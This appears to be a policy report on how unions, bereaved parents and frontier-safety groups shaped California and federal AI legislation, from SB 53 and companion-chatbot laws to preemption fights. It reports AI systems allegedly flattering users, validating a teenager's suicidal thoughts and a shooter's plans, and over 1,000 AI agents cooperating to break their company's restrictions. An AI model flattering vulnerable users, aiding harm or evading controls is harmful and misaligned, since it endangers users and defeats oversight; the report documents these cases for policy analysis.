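California's legislature passed both SB 53 and SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025. SB 7 would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. It would also have barred them from using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Gonzalez supported the bill, saying "Bosses should have souls" (BenefitsPRO, 2025). The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, counted more than 550 "bossware" products on the market and warned that people had lost their jobs because of errors by some of them.

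The California Federation of Labor Unions supported both SB 7 and SB 53. SB 7's supporters were mainly labor groups and worker advocates, while SB 53 had a much broader coalition of safety researchers, children's organizations and one frontier developer, Anthropic. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 7 outright, but opposed SB 53 unless it was amended.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025) and vetoed SB 7 two weeks later. He agreed that employers' use of automated decisions could harm workers, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (quoted in the National Law Review). He also wanted to see how well recent state regulations worked before adding a new law.

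Newsom's veto of SB 7 and signing of SB 53 reversed the pattern of 2024, when he signed bills on present harms to performers and vetoed the frontier bill. The number of businesses affected is probably the best explanation. SB 7 would have applied to ordinary employers across the state, whereas SB 53 applied to a few developers that train extremely expensive models. Encode stressed in its letter that SB 53 would not burden smaller companies and would require little of large ones beyond what they already did voluntarily. SB 53 also followed recommendations from experts Newsom had chosen.

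CalChamber's arguments give unions and frontier advocates a reason to support each other's bills. In 2024 it objected that SB 1047 "regulates AI technology as opposed to its high-risk applications". SB 7 would have regulated an application, yet CalChamber (2025) welcomed its veto because the bill took a "sweeping approach". A business group can reasonably dislike the details of both bills, but legislators can't assume that regulating AI's users instead of its developers will end the opposition.

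Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 7 do not suggest that SB 53 crowded it out. A year later he signed SB 7's successor, SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other relevant information.

### Where their interests meet

Whistleblower protection is probably where the two agendas overlap most. The AFL-CIO wants it for any worker, public or private, who reports harm from AI. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but a developer can take a dangerous risk without breaking any law. SB 53 fills part of this gap by protecting an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no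 rule.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They would not cover an electrician at the same company who noticed such a risk, or a nurse who reported that a hospital's diagnostic software was missing infections. Business groups complained that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry. Unions could answer that complaint by seeking the same protections for all workers.

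Both groups also want companies to pay when their systems cause harm. The AFL-CIO wants penalties large enough to encourage developers to build safe systems. Frontier-safety groups make much the same argument for liability.

Slower deployment could also serve both causes. Requiring employers to negotiate before introducing AI would probably delay its use, and requiring developers to test models before release would probably delay the release. But the two delays have different purposes, so a union might quickly accept a dangerous model if the contract protected its members, and a safety inspector might approve a model that could replace an entire department.

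### A safe model can still replace workers

A union contract binds an employer but not the company that trained the model. A nurses' union can win the right to overrule software in patient care and still not know whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. The AFL-CIO's demand for a voice in AI research comes closest to influencing how companies build AI, but it applies mainly to publicly funded work and is meant to produce better tools for workers.

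Progress on safety could even make some jobs less secure. Employers hesitate to give important work to a system that invents facts or ignores instructions, and would have less reason to if researchers fixed those faults. The California laws on teachers and faculty require a person in the job no matter how reliable AI becomes or how well it teaches.

On protecting jobs, people who want to halt frontier development have more to offer unions than moderate safety groups do. A halt would prevent future models from replacing workers, whereas the published safety plans that SB 53 requires don't protect any jobs. But a halt would threaten other jobs, especially in construction.

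### Data centers divide the labor movement

Building-trades unions have often supported new data centers because their members build them. Those construction jobs can start this year, while most of the jobs AI might eliminate belong to members of other unions or to non-union workers. A moratorium on data centers might protect some office workers from automation, but it would immediately stop construction work.

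Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez wrote a bill for such a moratorium. In April 2026, Sanders held a press conference with the presidents of the AFL-CIO, the United Auto Workers and two national teachers' unions. The AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, called the race to advance AI without guardrails "reckless and dangerous" (Shapero, *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*). Development Docket's *Sanders and UAW's Fain Call for AI Moratorium* (2026) also lists the head of National Nurses United as a speaker. Its text describes the event as a call to regulate AI at work, although its title suggests that the autoworkers' president, Shawn Fain, backed the moratorium. Neither account names a building-trades leader among those present.

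Neither the AFL-CIO's principles nor the New York federation's policy positions on AI mention data centers. The omission helps federations that have to represent both electricians and teachers, whose interests in data centers may differ.

Frontier-safety advocates face a similar choice. A moratorium on data center construction could limit the computing power available for new models, but it could also turn construction unions against them. The ironworkers' council could easily support SB 53, which doesn't limit construction. It might find it harder to support a law that paused the training of larger models, since that might reduce demand for new data centers.

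### Sanders connects jobs to superintelligence

In a Senate speech in February 2026, Sanders warned of mass unemployment, greater inequality and existential risk. Gairola (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech*, reported the speech under a heading about nearly 100 million jobs being at risk. A draft AI bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) the following month quoted executives who expected huge job losses, including the head of Microsoft AI, who predicted that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Sanders used similar quotations when he presented the data center bill with Ocasio-Cortez, according to Gizmodo.

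In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department sets safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

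Sen. Bernie Sanders' office argued in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that companies were losing control of their systems. The announcement, which did not mention jobs, cited an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions.

Sanders connects job loss and AI safety by focusing on the executives in charge of AI. He quotes executives who say that AI will replace most workers, and points out that they also admit they don't fully understand it. He concludes that a few very rich people should not make such decisions for everyone else. This argument fits labor politics well, but it depends on taking the executives' forecasts seriously. A worker who thinks they exaggerate how many jobs AI will replace might also doubt what they say about superintelligence.

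*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Such a system could do many white-collar jobs, so banning it would keep it from replacing those workers. But the ban would not stop narrower software from replacing drivers or call-center workers.

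The American Federation of Teachers and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute have endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban it permanently. Neither the bill's announcement nor Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names a union among the bill's supporters, though Cappelletti does name an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer.

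Senator Josh Hawley's bipartisan AI bill might appeal more directly to unions because it includes labor protections. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators of both parties expected no progress on Hawley's bill, Sanders's ban or a third bill that would require shutdown mechanisms. With no vote expected, national unions could avoid taking a position on a ban that some of their members might welcome and others might see as a threat to their work.

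## How did parents and critics of companion chatbots change AI law?

Parents whose children died after long exchanges with chatbots could not bargain over AI as unions can with employers, so they sued. Within two years of the first lawsuit, California passed two laws on companion chatbots. The second requires risk assessments and outside audits, which advocates of frontier oversight also want.

### What the lawsuits allege

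Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in 2024. He had developed a romantic relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for wrongful death that fall.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from asking his family for help and gave him extensive advice on methods, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). According to court filings cited by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's office (2026), the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more than Adam did. These are claims in a lawsuit, and OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death.

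According to the complaints, what the chatbots wrote resulted from design decisions. Much of the argument concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user. Developers adjust a trained model using people's ratings of its answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. The model can therefore learn to affirm whatever a user believes, including that life is hopeless. A Stanford study cited by the Assembly committee found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. Apps can also prolong a relationship by remembering earlier conversations and sending unprompted messages.

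The family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who died in 2023, alleges that Character.AI's chatbots manipulated her emotions and encouraged her isolation. Adam Raine's parents also accuse OpenAI of cutting short its safety tests to release GPT-4o, the model he used, sooner. That allegation concerns a developer's conduct before release, which frontier rules also try to govern.

Causation may be hard to prove. A teenager may confide in a chatbot because he is already suicidal, and a court then has to decide how much the product contributed to his death.

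In September 2025, Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Raine said a homework tool had gradually become his son's confidant. Six weeks later, Hawley introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

### How the cases stand

In May 2025 a federal judge rejected Character.AI's argument that the First Amendment barred Garcia's suit, and let the case go ahead on the theory that the chatbot was a defective product. At that early stage, a court asks only whether the law would allow the claim if the allegations were true. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the product caused Setzer's death. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive but don't have to follow it.

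The cases against OpenAI are still open. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three San Francisco suits against the company over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. By December, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in the city, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who did not yet know whether the law can hold a frontier developer responsible.

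The lawsuits influenced products before any of them reached a verdict. OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts and receive alerts about acute distress. Character.AI announced that it would ban users under 18.

State governments then joined the litigation. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated the suits, share lawyers and filed complaints with large identical passages. Many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over social media. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI answers that it has built strong protections for young users.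 All eight states voted for Donald Trump in 2024, so the pressure on AI companies over children's safety comes from the right as well as the left.

A claim that a company deceived consumers can succeed without proof that its product caused a particular death. The same legal theory could apply to a developer that misdescribed its tests for biological weapons risks. But a company might comply by advertising more honestly, without changing the model.

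Attorneys general had already asked for much more than honest advertising. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, about chatbots that flattered users or encouraged delusions. They wanted safety tests before release, recall procedures, protection for employees who raise concerns, and outside audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also asked companies to let independent researchers evaluate systems before release and publish the results without the companies' permission. The letter was only a request, but apart from its subject, what it asked for closely resembles what frontier-safety groups demand.

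### SB 243 and the veto of AB 1064

Governor Newsom signed Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 on October 13, 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters, but general assistants such as ChatGPT can qualify, which brings some frontier developers under chatbot law.

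SB 243 applies to operators who make companion chatbots available to Californians. They must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. For users they knew were minors, the law required a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material. An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

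Early versions of SB 243 also required outside audits. The trade association TechNet told the Assembly committee that legislators removed that requirement after companies explained the cost and the risk of disclosing proprietary information.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's stricter bill, AB 1064, would have banned offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexually explicit interactions with them. According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the Senate had already limited the bill to the most harmful behavior and removed several provisions that drew opposition.

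The problem was the phrase "foreseeably capable". Developers can make harmful answers less likely, but they can rarely rule them out, especially when a user tries to provoke them. Read strictly, the bill could have kept almost every general chatbot away from minors. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, warning that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban". He argued in his veto message that young people cannot prepare for a future full of AI if the law stops them from using it. Supporters could reasonably reply that a company should not offer children a product it can't make safe.

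AB 1064 came closer than SB 243 to blocking releases, because a chatbot's capabilities would have determined whether a company could offer it to children at all. Newsom vetoed it, as he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have restricted the release of dangerous models, a year earlier. He seems more willing to sign laws that require companies to assess and reduce risks than laws that could keep a product off the market, though two vetoes are weak evidence.

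AB 1064 also had some influence outside California. In 2026 New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill that builds on its language.

### Adam's Law

In his veto message, Newsom promised to work with legislators on a new bill. Senator Steve Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Wicks wrote SB 1119, building partly on a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media had proposed and then shelved. Maria Raine, Adam's mother, testified for the bill. *A Victory for Children*, from Padilla's office, reports that it passed the Senate by 39 to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, as one of a set of bills to protect children online, according to CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

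The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, calls itself Adam's Law. It replaces SB 243's special rules for known minors, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027:

- Operators must either determine users' ages, mainly through a signal from the device or app store, or give every user the protections for children.
- By default, a child can use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these limits. The chatbot must also not send push notifications or carry memories from one conversation to the next unless a parent allows it.
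- Before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them. If it admits children, it must also publish a child safety policy.
- Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, or using excessive flattery, among other behavior.
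- If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.
- Independent auditors must check compliance every two years. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.
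- Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue over failures in crisis response, default settings and several other protections.

When a child is in imminent danger, the bill lets an operator provide the crisis line instead of notifying a parent, although Senator Padilla's office described parental notice as a requirement. The operator must notify a parent, where practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot. It must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

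The final law is also weaker than the June 2026 draft, which required annual risk assessments, annual audits, and an alert to a linked parent within 12 hours of any substantial risk of a covered harm. The draft also allowed punitive damages and gave researchers access to anonymized audit data. The California Chamber of Commerce had objected to several of these provisions, although its April letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), called the bill "an important step in the right direction". Companies did not get everything they wanted, since the outside audits they had kept out of SB 243 became law a year later.

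### The GUARD Act

Senator Josh Hawley's federal bill, the GUARD Act, would ban AI companions for everyone under 18 and require chatbots to verify users' ages. Chatbots would also have to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or commit violence, according to his office's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

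The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, 2026, while bereaved parents watched. Hawley told Fox News that the industry had lobbied hard against the bill at the last minute (*Hawley champions GUARD Act*). On May 11 the bill went onto the Senate's calendar of bills ready for the full chamber, and Congress Docket's *GUARD Act* lists no further action.

Despite a unanimous committee vote, senators are still pursuing different approaches. In June, the Republican John Curtis and the Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which emphasizes privacy and parents' control over chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Another Senate committee later advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*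 predicted that they would clash with a House-passed package that several senators considered "toothless".

The GUARD Act regulates who may use a companion chatbot and what any chatbot may do, so it is limited as a tool for frontier oversight in the same ways as other product rules.

### Which duties carry over to frontier models?

SB 1119 has more in common with frontier legislation. The table compares it with SB 53, California's frontier law.

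| Duty | SB 1119, for companion chatbots | SB 53, for frontier models | Could the chatbot rule serve frontier oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Risk assessment, measures to reduce risk, published policy | Published plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk | Yes, with different tests |
| Audit | Independent audit every two years | None required | Yes, with deeper access to models |
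| Incident report | Outsiders report to the operator; consumers complain to the attorney general | Developers report critical incidents to the state | Only partly |
| Liability | Civil penalties; suits by harmed children or their parents | Civil penalties that only the attorney general can seek | Partly |
| Age checks, session limits, alerts to parents | Required in some form | None | No |

Safety plan requirements would be the easiest to carry over to frontier law. Both laws make a company look for dangers and publish a description of its methods, but SB 1119 also requires reasonable measures against every child safety risk that the assessment identifies. A frontier law could apply the same requirement to biological or cyber risks. SB 1119's assessment is due before a chatbot reaches users, but a frontier law would need to require one earlier, because a frontier model may be dangerous while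 only its developer's staff can use it.

The tests will mostly differ, but they usefully overlap on whether safeguards weaken with extended use. SB 1119 requires operators to have controls that keep a chatbot's safety measures from weakening before they let it remember past conversations with older teenagers by default. A frontier developer also needs to know whether a model that refuses to help with a weapon will still refuse after hours of conversation.

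SB 1119's audit mainly examines compliance. The auditor reviews policies, internal controls and records of the operator's tests, but the law doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test the chatbot. Frontier auditors would probably need to examine the model itself, but the law's rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest would still be useful. For example, an operator may require auditors to inspect sensitive documents on its premises, and may not make their pay depend on the result.

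The legislature also prepared for a shared audit system by writing two versions of the audit section, one of which would apply if AB 1405, a bill by Bauer-Kahan, became law. That version omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 would supply them. Common standards could help frontier oversight more than the chatbot audits themselves, because the standards would create a profession of AI auditors that legislators could later use.

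SB 1119 and SB 53 both provide for incident reports, but SB 1119's approach is less suited to frontier AI. It gives outsiders a way to report problems to the operator and requires the attorney general to set up a consumer complaint system by 2028, but it does not require an operator to tell the state when a child dies. SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents themselves, which matters because the public may never see a failure inside a laboratory. SB 1119's duty to preserve conversations after serious self-harm would be more useful to borrow, since investigators of any AI incident need the records.

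A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 shows a gap between the two laws. An 18-year-old killed eight people, and court filings allege that ChatGPT validated the attacker's violent ideas and helped plan the attack. According to the Assembly committee, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but it did not alert Canadian police. SB 1119's alerts cover threats of suicide and self-harm, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even if California law had applied, neither law would clearly have required a warning.

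Liability reaches further if courts treat AI systems as products. Under SB 1119 itself, though, only children and their parents can sue, and they can't sue just because an operator skipped a risk assessment or an audit. A frontier developer might also cause more damage than it could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less.

Age checks and session limits have almost no use in frontier oversight. An adult can misuse a model to design a pathogen, and a developer can lose control of an internal system that no child uses. The age signal can't easily support checks on suspicious customers either, because California deliberately designed it to reveal an age bracket rather than a person's identity.

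### Who worked on both kinds of bill?

Encode is the clearest link between the two causes in California. It sponsored SB 53 and supported SB 1119, the chatbot bill, from its first hearings, and by July it was asking legislators to strengthen SB 1119. Common Sense Media and Transparency Coalition.ai also supported both bills. The Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project are not on the July list of SB 1119's supporters. Some children's advocates wanted a stricter bill. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed an early version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), and later offered its support if legislators adopted parts of New York's bill.

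Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, co-wrote SB 1119 and chairs the committee that examined SB 53. Staff who analyze both chatbot and frontier bills can notice when one duplicates the other. Her committee's staff suggested that SB 1119 use the same audit arrangements as other AI bills. This supports the idea that work on chatbots builds legislative expertise, though the committee had studied frontier bills before SB 1119.

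In Washington, The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which had supported New York's frontier bill, urged the Senate to pass the GUARD Act. Hawley has also worked on both issues. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that at a hearing on September 30, 2026, he called for legislation to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Two weeks earlier, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

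Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed licensing developers of advanced AI in 2023, so the parents' testimony can't have created their interest in regulating it. The testimony may have given them more allies and a bill that the whole Judiciary Committee would support. That would fit Birkland's view that focusing events speed up existing trends.

The Raines' public statement on SB 1119 is about the harm companion chatbots do to children, and contains no demand about frontier models in general. Other parents have gone further; Parents RISE!, for example, endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. Bereaved families don't owe any other cause their support, and frontier advocates can't assume they will get it.

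### Free speech, privacy and access

Civil liberties and privacy groups object that the GUARD Act's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Age verification is part of the problem, because a company can't identify minors without checking adults too. California addresses this with an age signal that tells an app only a user's age bracket. An operator can also skip the check and apply the child protections to everyone, but adults would then face limits meant for children until the operator knew their age.

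Alerts can endanger a child who confides in a chatbot about an abusive parent. SB 1119 bars operators from sending the alert for an imminent threat if it could put the child at risk of serious harm, and it lets chatbots give children information about abuse and neglect. The separate duty to notify a parent after serious self-harm has no such exception.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for a technology policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that many state bills copy age verification, content restrictions and bans that failed on social media, and might deprive children of useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. TechNet objected that a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork would face the same two-hour limit as a child talking to a romantic companion. Parents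 can lift the limit, but it remains in place for a teenager whose parent never links an account.

Exempting general assistants would solve that problem, but the rules would then not cover the type of chatbot Adam Raine was using. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have tried to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their key products.

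The main constitutional dispute is whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. The Assembly committee's staff argue that they generally do not, because no person chose the model's text in advance. They cite the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argues that the First Amendment matters only where restrictions on AI affect people's rights. They also cite Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 social media case, that constitutional protection may weaken as a system's decisions become less closely tied to a person's. The counterarguments are that a company's staff may carefully shape a model's answers to express their own views, and that users have a right to receive information.

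The committee's staff add that SB 1119 mostly targets content that would probably make an adult liable for saying it to a child. That argument is strong for sexual material or encouragement of suicide but weak for flattery, since adults may lawfully praise children as much as they like. The startup group American Innovators Network warned that an earlier ban on "excessive" sycophancy was so vague that it invited censorship. Legislators replaced it with a ban on praise "disproportionate to the context", which is hardly more precise.

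Frontier advocates have a stake in this dispute. If courts decide that chatbot output is fully protected speech, developers could use the same argument against a law that bars models from producing instructions for making a weapon. Requirements for audits and incident reports would be less vulnerable because they don't restrict what a model may output, but companies could still argue that a duty to publish information is compelled speech.

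## Has the alliance held together against federal preemption of state laws?

Congress could override California's frontier law and its two chatbot laws with a single act. Republicans in Congress have tried three times since May 2025 to override state AI laws, the third time with several Democrats. Performers, unions, parents' groups and catastrophic-risk advocates opposed these attempts, though they did not always sign the same letters. As of the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no such act.

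### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to a budget bill. The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, so the sponsors did not need Democratic votes. They proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones. *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper opposing the ban, argued that its loose wording could even block lawsuits by people injured by an AI system.

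Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, sent House leaders a letter from more than 140 organizations on May 19. The group's *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* (2025) names the American Federation of Musicians, the American Federation of Teachers and a union of Google workers among the signatories. The organizations warned about children's privacy, fraud by chatbots, rising rents and, last, AI that helps people attack critical infrastructure or produce biological weapons.

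Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on both frontier models and nearer harms, made a similar case in more detail. ARI (2025) pointed out that the ban would stop bills such as SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, and examined five areas of state law that the ban would also put at risk, including consumer protection and children's online safety.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, probably had the most influence on the outcome. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians' voices from AI copying. In late June, she and Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main advocate in the Senate, agreed on a compromise. It shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

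More than 130 organizations rejected the compromise on June 30. Common Sense Media, Encode, the Young People's Alliance and ARI headed the list, which also included the Future of Life Institute, musicians' organizations, families who had lost children, and conservative Christian groups. They objected that the exemption would protect very little, because legislators wrote many of the state laws to deal with problems that AI created. Those laws burden AI by design, they argued, so a company could challenge almost any of them.

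Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, saying that it still left children and creators exposed, and moved to strike the whole ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. Fewer senators opposed preemption in principle than that vote suggests. Once Blackburn had withdrawn, the ban had little chance, and even Cruz voted against it. Blackburn was open to a national law that protected children and creators, and proposed her own package in 2026.

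Each side has used the other's arguments when they shared an immediate goal. Encode and the Future of Life Institute defended the states' power to regulate frontier AI by signing the June 30 letter, whose arguments were about children, artists and consumers and did not mention frontier models or catastrophic risk. A few months later, California's labor federation signed a letter supporting SB 53 that discussed biological attacks and did not mention jobs.

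### The defense bill

*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that in November 2025, House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defense bill, and President Trump began publicly advocating it. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members find it hard to vote against it over one provision.

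Demand Progress gathered signatures from more than 250 organizations within days. Its *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists SAG-AFTRA, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Friends of the Earth among the signatories. The organizers reused the May letter's sentence about rents, civil rights and biological weapons word for word, evidently seeing no need to adjust the argument for a larger coalition.

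Some members of Congress also combined the causes. In a letter opposing the plan, Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, defended both Tennessee's ELVIS Act and SB 53, which she called a common-sense framework.

The most ambitious attempt to join present harms to catastrophic risk came from people who protect whistleblowers. *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) is a letter of December 2 from the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organizations and seven individuals. The individuals included Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, former OpenAI researchers, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has long warned about losing control of AI. They argued that preemption would remove three things:

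- **State safety standards**, such as rules that protect children from harmful algorithms. These standards also define which risks an employee can report.
- **Protection for people who report violations.** Many state whistleblower laws cover only breaches of the law, so an employee loses that protection once the underlying AI law has gone.
- **Protection for people who report catastrophic risks when no law has been broken.** SB 53 had just introduced this in California.

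The signatories cited Adam Raine's death as an example. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs in his conversations. The signatories argued that an employee who reported this outside the company might have saved his life but would have had no legal protection. Whether a report would have saved him is speculative, and SB 53 would not have protected the employee, because a single suicide falls far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. The letter supports wider whistleblower laws more than it shows that SB 53 protects children.

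The signatories also supported a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers, but said Congress must never trade it for preemption of state laws, because a right to report violations is of little use when there are few AI laws to violate.

Congressional leaders left preemption out of the defense bill text they released on December 7. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws four days later.

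### What the Great American AI Act offered

Unlike the first two proposals, the Great American AI Act offered frontier-safety groups something in return for the loss of state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner before finding Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had opposed the moratorium. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

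On May 21, 47 organizations wrote to Trahan while she was still negotiating. The Tech Oversight Project was the first signatory, and others included Encode, the Future of Life Institute, Parents RISE! and the American Federation of Teachers. They reminded her that parents who had lost children trusted her, and asked her to reject any deal that preempted state laws. They wrote about children, deepfakes, workers and the political spending of AI investors, but barely mentioned catastrophic risk.

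Trahan and Obernolte published their draft on June 4 with two other Democrats and two other Republicans. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. They would also have to hire independent auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. In return, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

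Bullock, a legal researcher who works on catastrophic risk, called the federal draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, mainly because it would let federal officials write detailed rules. Illinois had just passed a frontier law that requires audits, but AI companies there will choose and pay their own auditors. That gives auditors who want business a reason to be lenient, and Illinois officials have no explicit power to write rules against this. Under the federal draft, officials could set minimum standards for audits, regulate conflicts of interest and revoke a careless auditor's license.

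He also wanted the federal government to start building expertise. He argued that if AI soon creates severe national security risks, only the federal government will have the staff and legal authority to deal with them, and it can't acquire the necessary skills in a few months. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would authorize $100 million a year for the Commerce Department office, which was receiving $15 million at the time.

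Even so, Bullock thought the draft would do more harm than good as written. It did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a company's safety measures inadequate. It would protect whistleblowers only for reporting violations of federal law, which is less protection than SB 53 gives them. Worst of all, states could not respond to new dangers from 2027 through 2029, when he expected stronger laws to become politically possible.

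### What counts as regulating "development"?

The sponsors wanted Congress to regulate how companies develop models and states to regulate how people and companies use them. Trahan's office said the draft would preserve state laws on anything that happens after a model is deployed, along with product liability claims and general laws on civil rights, labor, copyright, child sexual abuse material and privacy. The office named only two laws outside frontier safety that would lose force: AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of a law on labeling AI-generated content. It said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, a word that Roll Call noted has no separate meaning in the bill.

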